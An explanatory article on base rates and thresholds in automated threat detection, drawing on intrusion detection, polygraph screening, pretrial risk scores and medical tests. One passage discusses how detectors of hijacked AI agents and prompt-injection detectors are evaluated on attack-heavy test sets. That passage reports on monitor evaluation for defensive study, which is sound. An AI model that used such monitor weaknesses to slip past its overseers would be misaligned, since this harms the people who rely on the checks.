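# Base rates and prior assumptions in automated threat detection

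## What does an alarm mean when real threats are rare?

Automated threat detection uses software to identify dangerous people, objects or events. Camera systems scan crowds for guns, and security programs check a company's computer logs for signs of intruders. Newer software monitors AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks on its own) for signs that an attacker has taken one over. Medical screening tests do a similar job, and much of the theory comes from medicine and psychology.

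A *threat* here means whatever the detector is meant to find, and a *benign case* is any examined person, object or event that is not a threat. Most detectors score each case and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. A guard or an analyst must then decide how seriously to take the alarm, which depends on how good the detector is and how common threats are among the cases it examines. When nearly every case is benign, most alarms can be false even if the detector has excellent error rates.

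### One table of counts

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 cases, and 100 of them are threats. It flags 90 of the 100 threats and 1% of the benign cases.

| | Threat | Benign case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The *base rate*, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of examined cases that are threats, here 100 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000. *Sensitivity* is the share of threats that the detector flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign cases that it flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. *Specificity* is one minus the false positive rate, or 99%. *Precision*, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real threats, 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it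 is 90% divided by 1%, so an alarm is 90 times as likely for a threat as for a benign case.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within one column of the table, so adding more benign cases changes neither of them. Precision is calculated across the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on the number of benign cases. A vendor who advertises a detector as "99% accurate" is usually quoting one of the column rates. A guard responding to an alarm needs to know the precision, and in this table eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

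If the same detector screens 100,000 cases and half of them are threats, it raises 45,000 true alarms and 500 false ones. Its precision is now 99%, although the detector hasn't changed.

### Bayes' rule and the precision formula

The rule that connects the columns to the row is Bayes' theorem, and its simplest form uses odds. The probability that a flagged case is a threat equals P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) / P(alarm), where the bar means "given". The probability that a flagged case is benign equals P(alarm | benign) × P(benign) / P(alarm). Divide the first expression by the second, and P(alarm) cancels:

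$$\frac{P(\text{threat}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{benign}\mid\text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{threat})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{benign})}$$

The odds of a threat after the alarm equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. In the table, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives 90 to 999, which matches the top row. The alarm makes a threat far more probable, but a false alarm is still more likely.

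The odds form also makes it easy to add evidence. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) gives the example of an infection that 10 people in 1,000 carry and a test with a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds of infection start at 10 to 990, and a positive result raises them to 80 to 990. A second positive result raises them to 640 to 990, so infection is still less likely than not. Multiplying a second time is valid only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, so alarms from two cameras that mistake the same umbrella for a rifle should not count as two pieces of evidence.

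Turning the odds back into a probability gives precision as a function of three numbers, with π for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, used this formula to explain rapid antigen tests for COVID-19. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats the institute's figures. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, a positive test is right 2.0% of the time when 5 in 10,000 people carry the virus, and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 do.

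This analysis assumes that *s* and *f* stay constant as π changes, which statisticians call prior shift. The assumption need not hold in practice, but at least one study lets us check the formula against real data. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) took a program that scans stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow official economic announcements, and compared its detections with the official release dates in three pools of candidate dates. Precision, the share of detections that were real, was 100% in the pool where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% of dates did, and 18.3% where only 10.5% did. Averaging the precision of the first two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the third, while the formula gives 17.7%.

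That is a close fit, though it comes from one market and one type of detector, and the calculation used the sensitivity measured in the poor pool itself. More important, the program was a bad detector all along, with a false positive rate of about 36%. A pool without benign dates could not have revealed this, because it contained nothing to flag wrongly.

### Axelsson's million audit records

Stefan Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search a system's logs for break-ins, in a paper called *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably had other duties. Such a site could produce about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries for actions on the system) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each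 leaving traces in about ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

At that base rate, about two thirds of a detector's alarms would be real if it had a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share falls to 58%. The site therefore needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be real.

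Counting alarms per day shows the same result more clearly. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day and at most two true ones. A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, so about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector never misses an intrusion.

Raising sensitivity improves precision much less than cutting false positives does. At the stricter rate, going from 70% to 100% sensitivity lifts precision from 58% to 67%, whereas cutting false positives tenfold with sensitivity still at 70% would lift it to 93%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits these systems more than the ability to recognize intrusions does.

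Axelsson's journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considers how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. No one had run experiments on this, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. He also compared published test results with the required false positive rate. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the target in laboratory conditions.

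The inputs are assumptions, as Axelsson said, because he had no measured intrusion rate to work from. The base rate also depends on the unit counted. With two intrusions among 24 users, the base rate per user per day is about 8%, far higher than the rate per event. But each user accounts for some 4,000 events, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes about 4% per user, and the officer still gets roughly one false alarm a day. A base rate is meaningful only alongside a false positive rate for the same unit. Quoting the base rate per user and the false positive rate per event makes a detector look better than it is.

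### How strong an alarm has to be

Run backwards, Bayes' rule shows how good a detector must be. For a share α of alarms to be right, the odds after an alarm must be at least α to (1 − α). Dividing by the odds before the alarm gives a lower bound on the likelihood ratio:

$$LR \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If the target is for half of all alarms to be real threats, the first fraction equals 1, and the required ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate is the number of benign cases per threat. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 999. A detector with 90% sensitivity needs a false positive rate of 0.9 / 999, or about 0.09%. The detector in the table of counts has a rate of 1%, about eleven times too high. Even with perfect sensitivity, the required rate would be about 0.1%.

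| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for half of alarms to be right | Highest false positive rate at 90% sensitivity | Likelihood ratio for nine in ten to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 10% | 81 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0.91% | 891 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.09% | 8,991 |
| 1 in 50,000 (Axelsson's site) | 49,999 | 0.0018% | 449,991 |

In the top row, threats and benign cases are equally common, so even a detector with no skill would be right in half of its alarms.

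Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this bound to the risk scores that US courts consult when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. The scores are meant to predict arrest for a violent felony during release, which happens to between 2% and 5% of defendants in most places. For a "high risk" label to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be 49 at a 2% base rate and 19 at 5%. Pollanen estimates from published evaluations that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6.

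In data from Broward County, Florida, the commercial risk score COMPAS flagged 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for a violent offense and 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate in those data was 17.3%, because they used a broader definition of violence, and 47% of the people flagged were later arrested for a violent offense. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio would reduce that share to 12%. Pollanen restates this as a "number needed to detain", meaning that at the 3% base rate a court would hold eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offense.

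The algebra is correct, but the inputs are open to dispute. The 12% is a projection that assumes a likelihood ratio measured on a broad outcome also holds for a narrower, rarer one. The base rates come from released defendants, so they are too low if judges already detain the most dangerous people. Pollanen responds that even if the rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16. The bound is also less firm than the title suggests, because a stricter cutoff usually raises the likelihood ratio, though it lowers sensitivity. For the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted of the modern tools, Pollanen expects that a cutoff strict enough to pass 50% precision would flag very few people and miss most of those it should catch. Pollanen takes the 50% target from the legal standard of "more likely than not"; it does not follow from the bound.

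A detector that counts warning signs can have different likelihood ratios for different groups, depending on their police records. In Pollanen's hypothetical example, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but police record more arrests and charges among the harmless members of one group. The detector catches 62.4% of violent people in both groups, but its false positive rate is 14.8% in the group with more records and 1.1% in the other. Its precision is therefore 11% in the first group and 64% in the second.

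### Why people misread alarms

People often neglect base rates when they judge evidence. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave many students a puzzle devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness says it was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies colors correctly 80% of the time. The witness is in effect a detector with a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85, so the odds after the testimony are 12 to 17, which is a probability of 41%. The most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the proportions of Blue and Green cabs. Only about a tenth of the respondents gave an answer close to 41%.

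This habit of neglecting the background frequency in favor of the specific evidence is called the *base-rate fallacy*. Concern about it predates the experiments. Bar-Hillel traces the concern to a 1955 paper in which Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned the designers and users of psychological tests that they were ignoring base rates. She also notes that legal writers used the argument against preventive detention in the 1970s, half a century before Pollanen quantified it.

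Kahneman and Tversky (1973) ran the first controlled experiments on how people use base rates, in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told one group that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the groups by a factor of more than five, but the average estimates were 50% and 55%. People used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, but when they had a sketch written to be useless, they answered 50% whatever the mix. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people were judging by resemblance, while Bar-Hillel argued that people discard the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the case in hand. Either tendency would probably lead a guard looking at a blurry picture of something gun-shaped to overestimate the chance that it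 is a gun when guns are rare.

Medical training does not reliably prevent people from misinterpreting positive test results. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems about such results, with the figures in percentages. On the easiest problem, 65% of all participants were wrong, and on the hardest, 93% were. The physicians as a group did not score significantly better than the students, and participants tended to be confident in their wrong answers. The sample was small and came from two hospitals, but the results are consistent with decades of earlier findings.

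People interpret alarms more accurately when they are given counts instead of percentages. If 90 of 100 threats and 999 of 99,900 benign cases set off the alarm, the reader only has to compare 90 with 999, and those counts already reflect the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) called such counts natural frequencies in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In their experiments, 48% of answers were right with counts and 22% with probabilities, according to a later review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower averages, 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities, as cited by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

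Presenting the problem as counts helps a good deal, but three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into percentages before calculating. The advantage also depends on the task. In Schulz and colleagues' trial of 329 students, 36.2% found the right answer for a single positive test using counts, against 21.6% using odds and likelihood ratios. For two positive tests in a row, odds did better, with 10.6% right against 4.9% using counts. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, point out that training improves answers in either format, which suggests that people who handle alarms for a living could learn to do better.

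### Tests full of threats

An analyst who understands base rates still needs suitable performance figures for the detector, and most published figures come from test sets where threats are far more common than in ordinary use. Real threats are rare and hard to collect, so developers gather or manufacture examples for testing. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. In the test sets that included both threats and normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share to see how it affected the results.

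Detectors of prompt injection, text that smuggles an attacker's instructions into a language model, undergo similar tests. The test mixture in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) is 88.2% attacks, which the paper warns is not a natural rate. A program that flagged every input would have 88.2% precision on this mixture. If a detector has a likelihood ratio of 75, the precision formula gives the share of its alarms that are real as 89% when there are nine benign inputs for each attack, 43% when there are 99, and 7% when there are 999.

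A buyer who sees only the 89% knows how the detector performed on the test set. The base rate is usually far lower where the detector will be used, and often no one has measured it there.

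## How does a detector's threshold assume that threats are common?

The false positive rate in the precision formula depends on the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. The best setting depends on how common threats are and how much worse it is to miss a threat than to raise a false alarm. A developer who considers neither still ends up with a threshold that suits some base rate, often one half with the usual tools and test sets.

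### Two bell curves

In signal detection theory, a detector's ability to tell threats from benign cases is separate from the position of its threshold. In the simplest version, every case receives a score. Benign scores form a bell curve centered on 0, and threat scores form a bell curve of the same width centered further to the right. The distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the detector can't tell threats from benign cases. At a d′ of 2, the curves still overlap, so some benign cases score higher than some threats.

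The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and every case to the right of it sets off an alarm. Sensitivity is therefore the share of the threat curve to the right of the line, and the false positive rate is the share of the benign curve to the right of it. If *t* is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

$$s = 1-\Phi(t-d'), \qquad f = 1-\Phi(t)$$

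With a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, halfway between the centers, sensitivity is 84% and the false positive rate is 16%. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Only a detector with a larger d′ can catch more threats without flagging more benign cases.

A *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves of better detectors bulge toward the upper left corner. The area under the curve, AUROC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case. If threat and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), or 0.92 when d′ is 2.

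### Where the threshold should go

Suppose a case has the score *x*. If the detector stays silent and the case is a threat, the owner pays the cost of a miss. If the detector raises an alarm and the case is benign, the owner pays the cost of a false alarm. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is then worth raising when its expected cost is lower than the expected cost of silence:

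$$P(\text{benign}\mid x)\, C_{\text{false alarm}} < P(\text{threat}\mid x)\, C_{\text{miss}}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat given the score are the odds beforehand multiplied by LR(x), the height of the threat curve at *x* divided by the height of the benign curve. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule for the best threshold:

$$LR(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

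LR(x) is the likelihood ratio of one exact score, while the likelihood ratio of an alarm covers every score above the threshold. In the example, the two curves are equally high at a score of 1, so LR(x) is 1 there. But an alarm from a detector with its threshold at 1 has a likelihood ratio of 84/16, or about 5.3.

For bell curves of equal width, LR(x) is exp(d′x − d′²/2), and the best threshold is

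$$t^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}\right)$$

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the curves. The logarithm is zero when threats and benign cases are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, and it grows as threats become rarer. The table gives the best thresholds for a detector with a d′ of 2 under three sets of assumptions, and shows how each would perform where 1 case in 1,000 is a threat.

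| Assumptions | Best threshold | Threats caught | False positive rate | False alarms per real one at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of cases are threats, equal costs | 1 | 84% | 16% | about 190 |
| 1 in 1,000, a miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | about 36 |
| 1 in 1,000, equal costs | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 0.6 |

In the last row, the detector almost never raises an alarm, because a detector of this quality is of almost no use at that base rate if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Few people who run gun detectors or intrusion monitors would say the two errors are equally bad, so the middle row is closer to their situation, though the figure of 100 is only an illustration.

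Leaving the threshold at 1 can be worse than having no detector. If 100 of 100,000 cases are threats and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, having no detector is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, because every threat is missed. A threshold of 1 produces 16 misses and about 15,850 false alarms, together as bad as about 17,400 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 2.15 reduces that total to about 7,200.

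At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a threshold of 1 is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone guarding a school against gunmen might hold that view, and then the low threshold is defensible. It is a problem when nobody has made that judgment and the threshold is low only because the developer tested the detector on equal numbers of threats and benign cases.

If a detector's scores are trustworthy probabilities, the rule simplifies to raising an alarm when the probability of a threat exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed threat. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, which means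 accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries which thresholds were reasonable, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. The range reflects disagreement about the costs, which more test data can't settle.

The exact figures in the table depend on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. A false positive rate of four in a million comes from the extreme tail of the benign curve, where real scores seldom follow a simple formula, and a developer would need millions of benign cases to measure it. The direction of the shift doesn't depend on the shape of the curves, because the derivation of the rule doesn't use that shape.

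### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In the early 2000s the US Department of Energy, worried about security at its national laboratories, asked the National Research Council whether lie detectors could identify staff who posed a threat. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response while a person answers questions, and an examiner scores the record. The council's committee included John Swets, a pioneer of signal detection theory.

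The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied a hypothetical test with an AUROC of 0.90 (a d′ of about 1.8) to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. The *false positive index* in the table is the number of innocent people who fail the test for each guilty person who fails it.

| Share of liars the threshold catches | Suspects who fail: guilty / innocent | Index | Employees who fail: spies / innocent | Index |
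|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,000 / 800 | 0.2 | 8 / 1,598 | 200 |
| 50% | 2,500 / 170 | 0.07 | 5 / 340 | 68 |
| 20% | 1,000 / 19 | 0.02 | 2 / 39 | 20 |

At the 80% setting, five out of six suspects who fail are guilty, but only about one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. The strictest setting cuts the false alarms among employees to 39, but it also lets eight of the ten spies pass.

The National Research Council concluded that the base rate is "by far the most important" influence on the index, ahead of accuracy and threshold. Going from 1 liar in 2 people to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the index by about 1,000. Changing the threshold from catching 80% of liars to catching 20% divides it by ten. Improving the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, with the threshold set to catch half the liars, divides it by a little more than three. This ranking depends on how far each factor can realistically vary. But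 base rates do differ a thousandfold between suspects in police interviews and employees of a laboratory, and no known lie detector could be improved enough to make up for that.

The Council called a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most liars and "friendly" if it spares most honest people. For a test with an AUROC of 0.80, the Council's example of a suspicious threshold catches 88% of liars and wrongly accuses half of honest people, while its friendly threshold catches 50% of liars and wrongly accuses 12% of honest people. To reduce the harm from errors, the suspicious threshold suits groups in which most people are guilty, and the friendly one suits groups in which almost no one is.

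Several federal agencies seemed to use friendly thresholds without saying so. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, or 3%, had reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance in its counterintelligence examinations. In the two-curve model with an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that flags 3% of honest people catches about a quarter of liars. Yet the committee found that officials widely believed passing the test cleared a person of suspicion. It noted that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed several such tests.

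This failure doesn't show up in the percentage of correct verdicts. Among the employees, the three thresholds are right 84%, 97% and 99.5% of the time, so the one that lets eight spies through scores highest. If every employee were called honest, 99.9% of the verdicts would be right.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a threat. Of the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's screening program, 85 showed a significant response, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor lapses. Some officials took the admissions as proof that the test had been right every time. But all 85 were false alarms if the aim was to find serious breaches, and if minor lapses counted, the program had probably missed a great many, because almost everyone with a security clearance was said to have committed at least one.

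These tables describe a more accurate test than the agencies had. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of specific incidents, mostly staged ones, and it expected real screening to be less accurate. The assumed AUROC of 0.90 was deliberately generous. The committee warned against taking figures from the bell-curve model literally, though it expected them to be the right order of magnitude. Its chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, said in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) that national security was "too important to be left to such a blunt instrument." In its executive summary, the committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees, though they might deter some spies or prompt confessions.

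### Training on equal numbers

Most modern detectors are models trained on examples of threats and benign cases to estimate the probability that a new case is a threat. That estimate combines the evidence in the case with the proportion of threats in the training examples, just as Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with a base rate. A developer who trains on equal numbers of threats and benign cases has therefore given the model a base rate of one half.

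When threats are rare, a learner that minimizes its total errors can do well by ignoring them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while a rule that called every case normal would have scored 97.68%. Developers usually respond by rebalancing the training set. They discard benign cases (undersampling), duplicate the rare ones (oversampling), or create artificial rare cases. SMOTE, the best-known way to create them, places each new case at a random point between a real one and one of its nearest neighbors. More than 34,000 works cite the 2002 paper that introduced it.

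Class weights have the same effect without changing the data. The developer sets the training to count each error on a rare case more heavily, commonly in inverse proportion to the class's frequency. With one threat per 999 benign cases, an error on a threat counts 999 times as much as an error on a benign case. This is the same relative weighting of errors that made a threshold of 1 the best choice in the earlier example.

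Musayev (2026) notes in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* that mainstream machine learning libraries by default classify a case as positive when its estimated probability reaches 0.5. A balanced training set implies that threats and benign cases are equally common, and a cut-off of 0.5 adds the assumption that missed threats and false alarms are equally bad. Intharah and colleagues show that if the scores form two bell curves of equal width, a classifier trained on balanced data puts its threshold exactly midway between their peaks. In the example with a d′ of 2, that is the threshold of 1.

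A balanced model's scores are also easy to misread. At a field base rate of 1 in 1,000, a case that scores 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of being a threat, because the evidence leaves the odds unchanged. A case that scores 0.99 has about a 9% chance. Developers can rescale the scores if they know the base rates in training and in the field, but a guard who sees "99%" on a screen has no way of knowing that the score needs rescaling.

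Experiments confirm that rebalancing mostly moves the threshold. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling for 636 combinations of dataset and learning method, scoring the results by G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity) and AUROC. SMOTE gave a better G-mean in 83.5% of the comparisons but a better AUROC in only 49.7%, with a median AUROC gain of zero. G-mean ignores precision and is highest at the midpoint between equal bell curves, so the threshold shift that balancing produces raises it. With two of the stronger learning methods, tuning the threshold on unbalanced data gave a better G-mean than SMOTE.

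Rebalancing the training data makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, both as they were and rebalanced to equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, and tested them on patients in the original proportions. Duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones and creating synthetic ones with SMOTE each lowered AUROC slightly, by 0.002 to 0.01. Each also worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, by 0.029 to 0.080. The rarest outcome affected 1.85% of cases, which is common by the standards of threat detection.

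Some resampling methods do more damage than others. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across five datasets. Undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one. The paper attributes most of this increase to the small training sets that undersampling leaves. But it also reports that correcting for the altered base rate repairs the damage, which suggests that the false base rate caused much of it.

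Some evidence favors rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by György Kovács in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees on 104 datasets from 0.812 to 0.881, so it can help weaker models separate the classes. Musayev tested four types of model on 45 tasks. Tuning the threshold raised F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.059 on average, and combining tuning with SMOTE raised it by 0.076. But the median gain was 0.026 with or without SMOTE, 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and no task had a class rarer than 1 in 179.

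Musayev's results also show that a cut-off of 0.5 can be too strict. When threats are rare, a model trained on the natural proportions gives few cases a probability above 0.5, so it misses many threats. The same default therefore produces many false alarms after balanced training and almost no alarms after natural training, in both cases without any decision about how much a miss matters.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

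Many developers replace the default by trying every threshold on a set of labeled cases and keeping the one with the best score. The chosen threshold then depends on the proportion of threats in that set. Maximizing accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, minimizes total errors, so it treats missed threats and false alarms as equally bad and assumes that threats are as common in use as they are in the set. For the detector with a d′ of 2, maximizing accuracy gives a threshold of 1 on a balanced set and 4.45 on a set with 1 threat in 1,000.

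F1 behaves similarly. It is twice the number of true alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all threats, so it does not count benign cases correctly left unflagged. On a balanced set, the same detector reaches its best F1, 0.84, at a threshold of about 0.85. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that threshold gives an F1 below 0.01 and about 226 false alarms per real one. Tuning F1 on cases in the true proportions would instead have given a threshold of about 3.1, which catches 13% of the threats with seven false alarms for each one caught.

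*CODE-II* (2025), a large collection of heart recordings for training diagnostic software, follows this common practice. It sets the threshold for each diagnosis by maximizing F1 on validation data, then applies that threshold unchanged to the test set. It acknowledges that the resulting figures depend on how common each condition is.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that doctors should not set thresholds by maximizing statistics. Of the 32 performance measures they reviewed, F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. The first test is that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score. The second is that the measure should either leave out how harmful each kind of error is or account for it properly. They also criticize the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) because maximizing it treats the two rates as equally important. In the bell-curve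 example, maximizing it gives a threshold of 1 at every base rate.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC cannot reveal a misplaced threshold. It depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so it is the same whichever threshold is in use. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if the ovarian tumor program divided all its probabilities by 100, no patient would reach the threshold for extensive surgery, yet its AUROC would stay at 0.91. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, since each comparison pairs one threat with one benign case, however many of each there are.

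In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive, and found that AUROC was the same for all three mixtures. In another simulation, one point on a single ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were.

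Some researchers therefore prefer the *precision-recall curve*, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) for every threshold. The area under it is called AUPRC. For the detector with a d′ of 2, AUPRC is about 0.92 when half the cases are threats and about 0.06 when 1 in 1,000 cases is a threat, while AUROC is 0.92 at both base rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots of rare-event classifiers can mislead readers, who misinterpret specificity. A false positive rate of 1% looks tiny on the plot, and readers forget how many benign cases it applies to. Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich had earlier warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much rarer than the other.

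Defenders of the ROC curve reply that it describes the detector, while the precision-recall curve describes the detector and one particular dataset together. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting or dividing out the base rate's effect on AUPRC and found that no simple adjustment worked. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also favors AUROC because it makes comparisons steadier when the base rate changes. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small or positives are very rare, as is usual when testing a threat detector.

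McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived the difference between the two areas. If *t* is a threshold placed at the score of a randomly chosen threat, f(t) is the false positive rate there, and E is the average over threats, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[f(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

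AUROC counts every false positive equally. AUPRC divides each one by the share of cases that score above the threshold. That share is small when the threshold is high, so AUPRC penalizes false positives among the highest scores most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are harmful and fairness between groups is not a concern, and AUROC when misses are harmful. In simulations with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC favored the group with more positives, sometimes at the other group's expense. The effect was mixed and mild in real data. McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for rare events, and 167 of those papers cited no source.

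Threat detection fits neither of their recommendations neatly, because a missed gunman is a disaster and a guard can check only so many alarms. One compromise is to measure the area under only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is low. In another of Richardson and colleagues' simulations, the full AUROC could not distinguish two classifiers that performed very differently on the highest-scoring cases, but the area up to a false positive rate of 10% could. For rare threats, the limit would have to be far lower, near the 0.1% required at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign test cases would yield only ten false alarms.

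Replacing AUROC with AUPRC doesn't help if the test set is full of threats, because AUPRC then uses the test set's base rate.

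## Do error rates measured among likely cases hold for everyone else?

The precision formula keeps a detector's error rates fixed while the base rate changes, but places with different base rates usually differ in other ways too. Threats may be more or less obvious, and benign cases may look more or less like threats. Medicine has the most evidence on how much these differences affect error rates, because researchers often evaluate the same diagnostic test in groups with very different rates of disease.

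### Error rates across 6,909 studies

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 6,909 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Each meta-analysis combines studies of the same question, so comparing its high-prevalence studies with its low-prevalence ones keeps the test and the disease roughly constant.

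They left out 571 case-control studies, in which researchers recruit one group of people who have the disease and another group who don't. The share of sick people in such a study depends on how many of each the researchers recruit, and sick and healthy people may be easier to tell apart there than among the patients a doctor would normally test.

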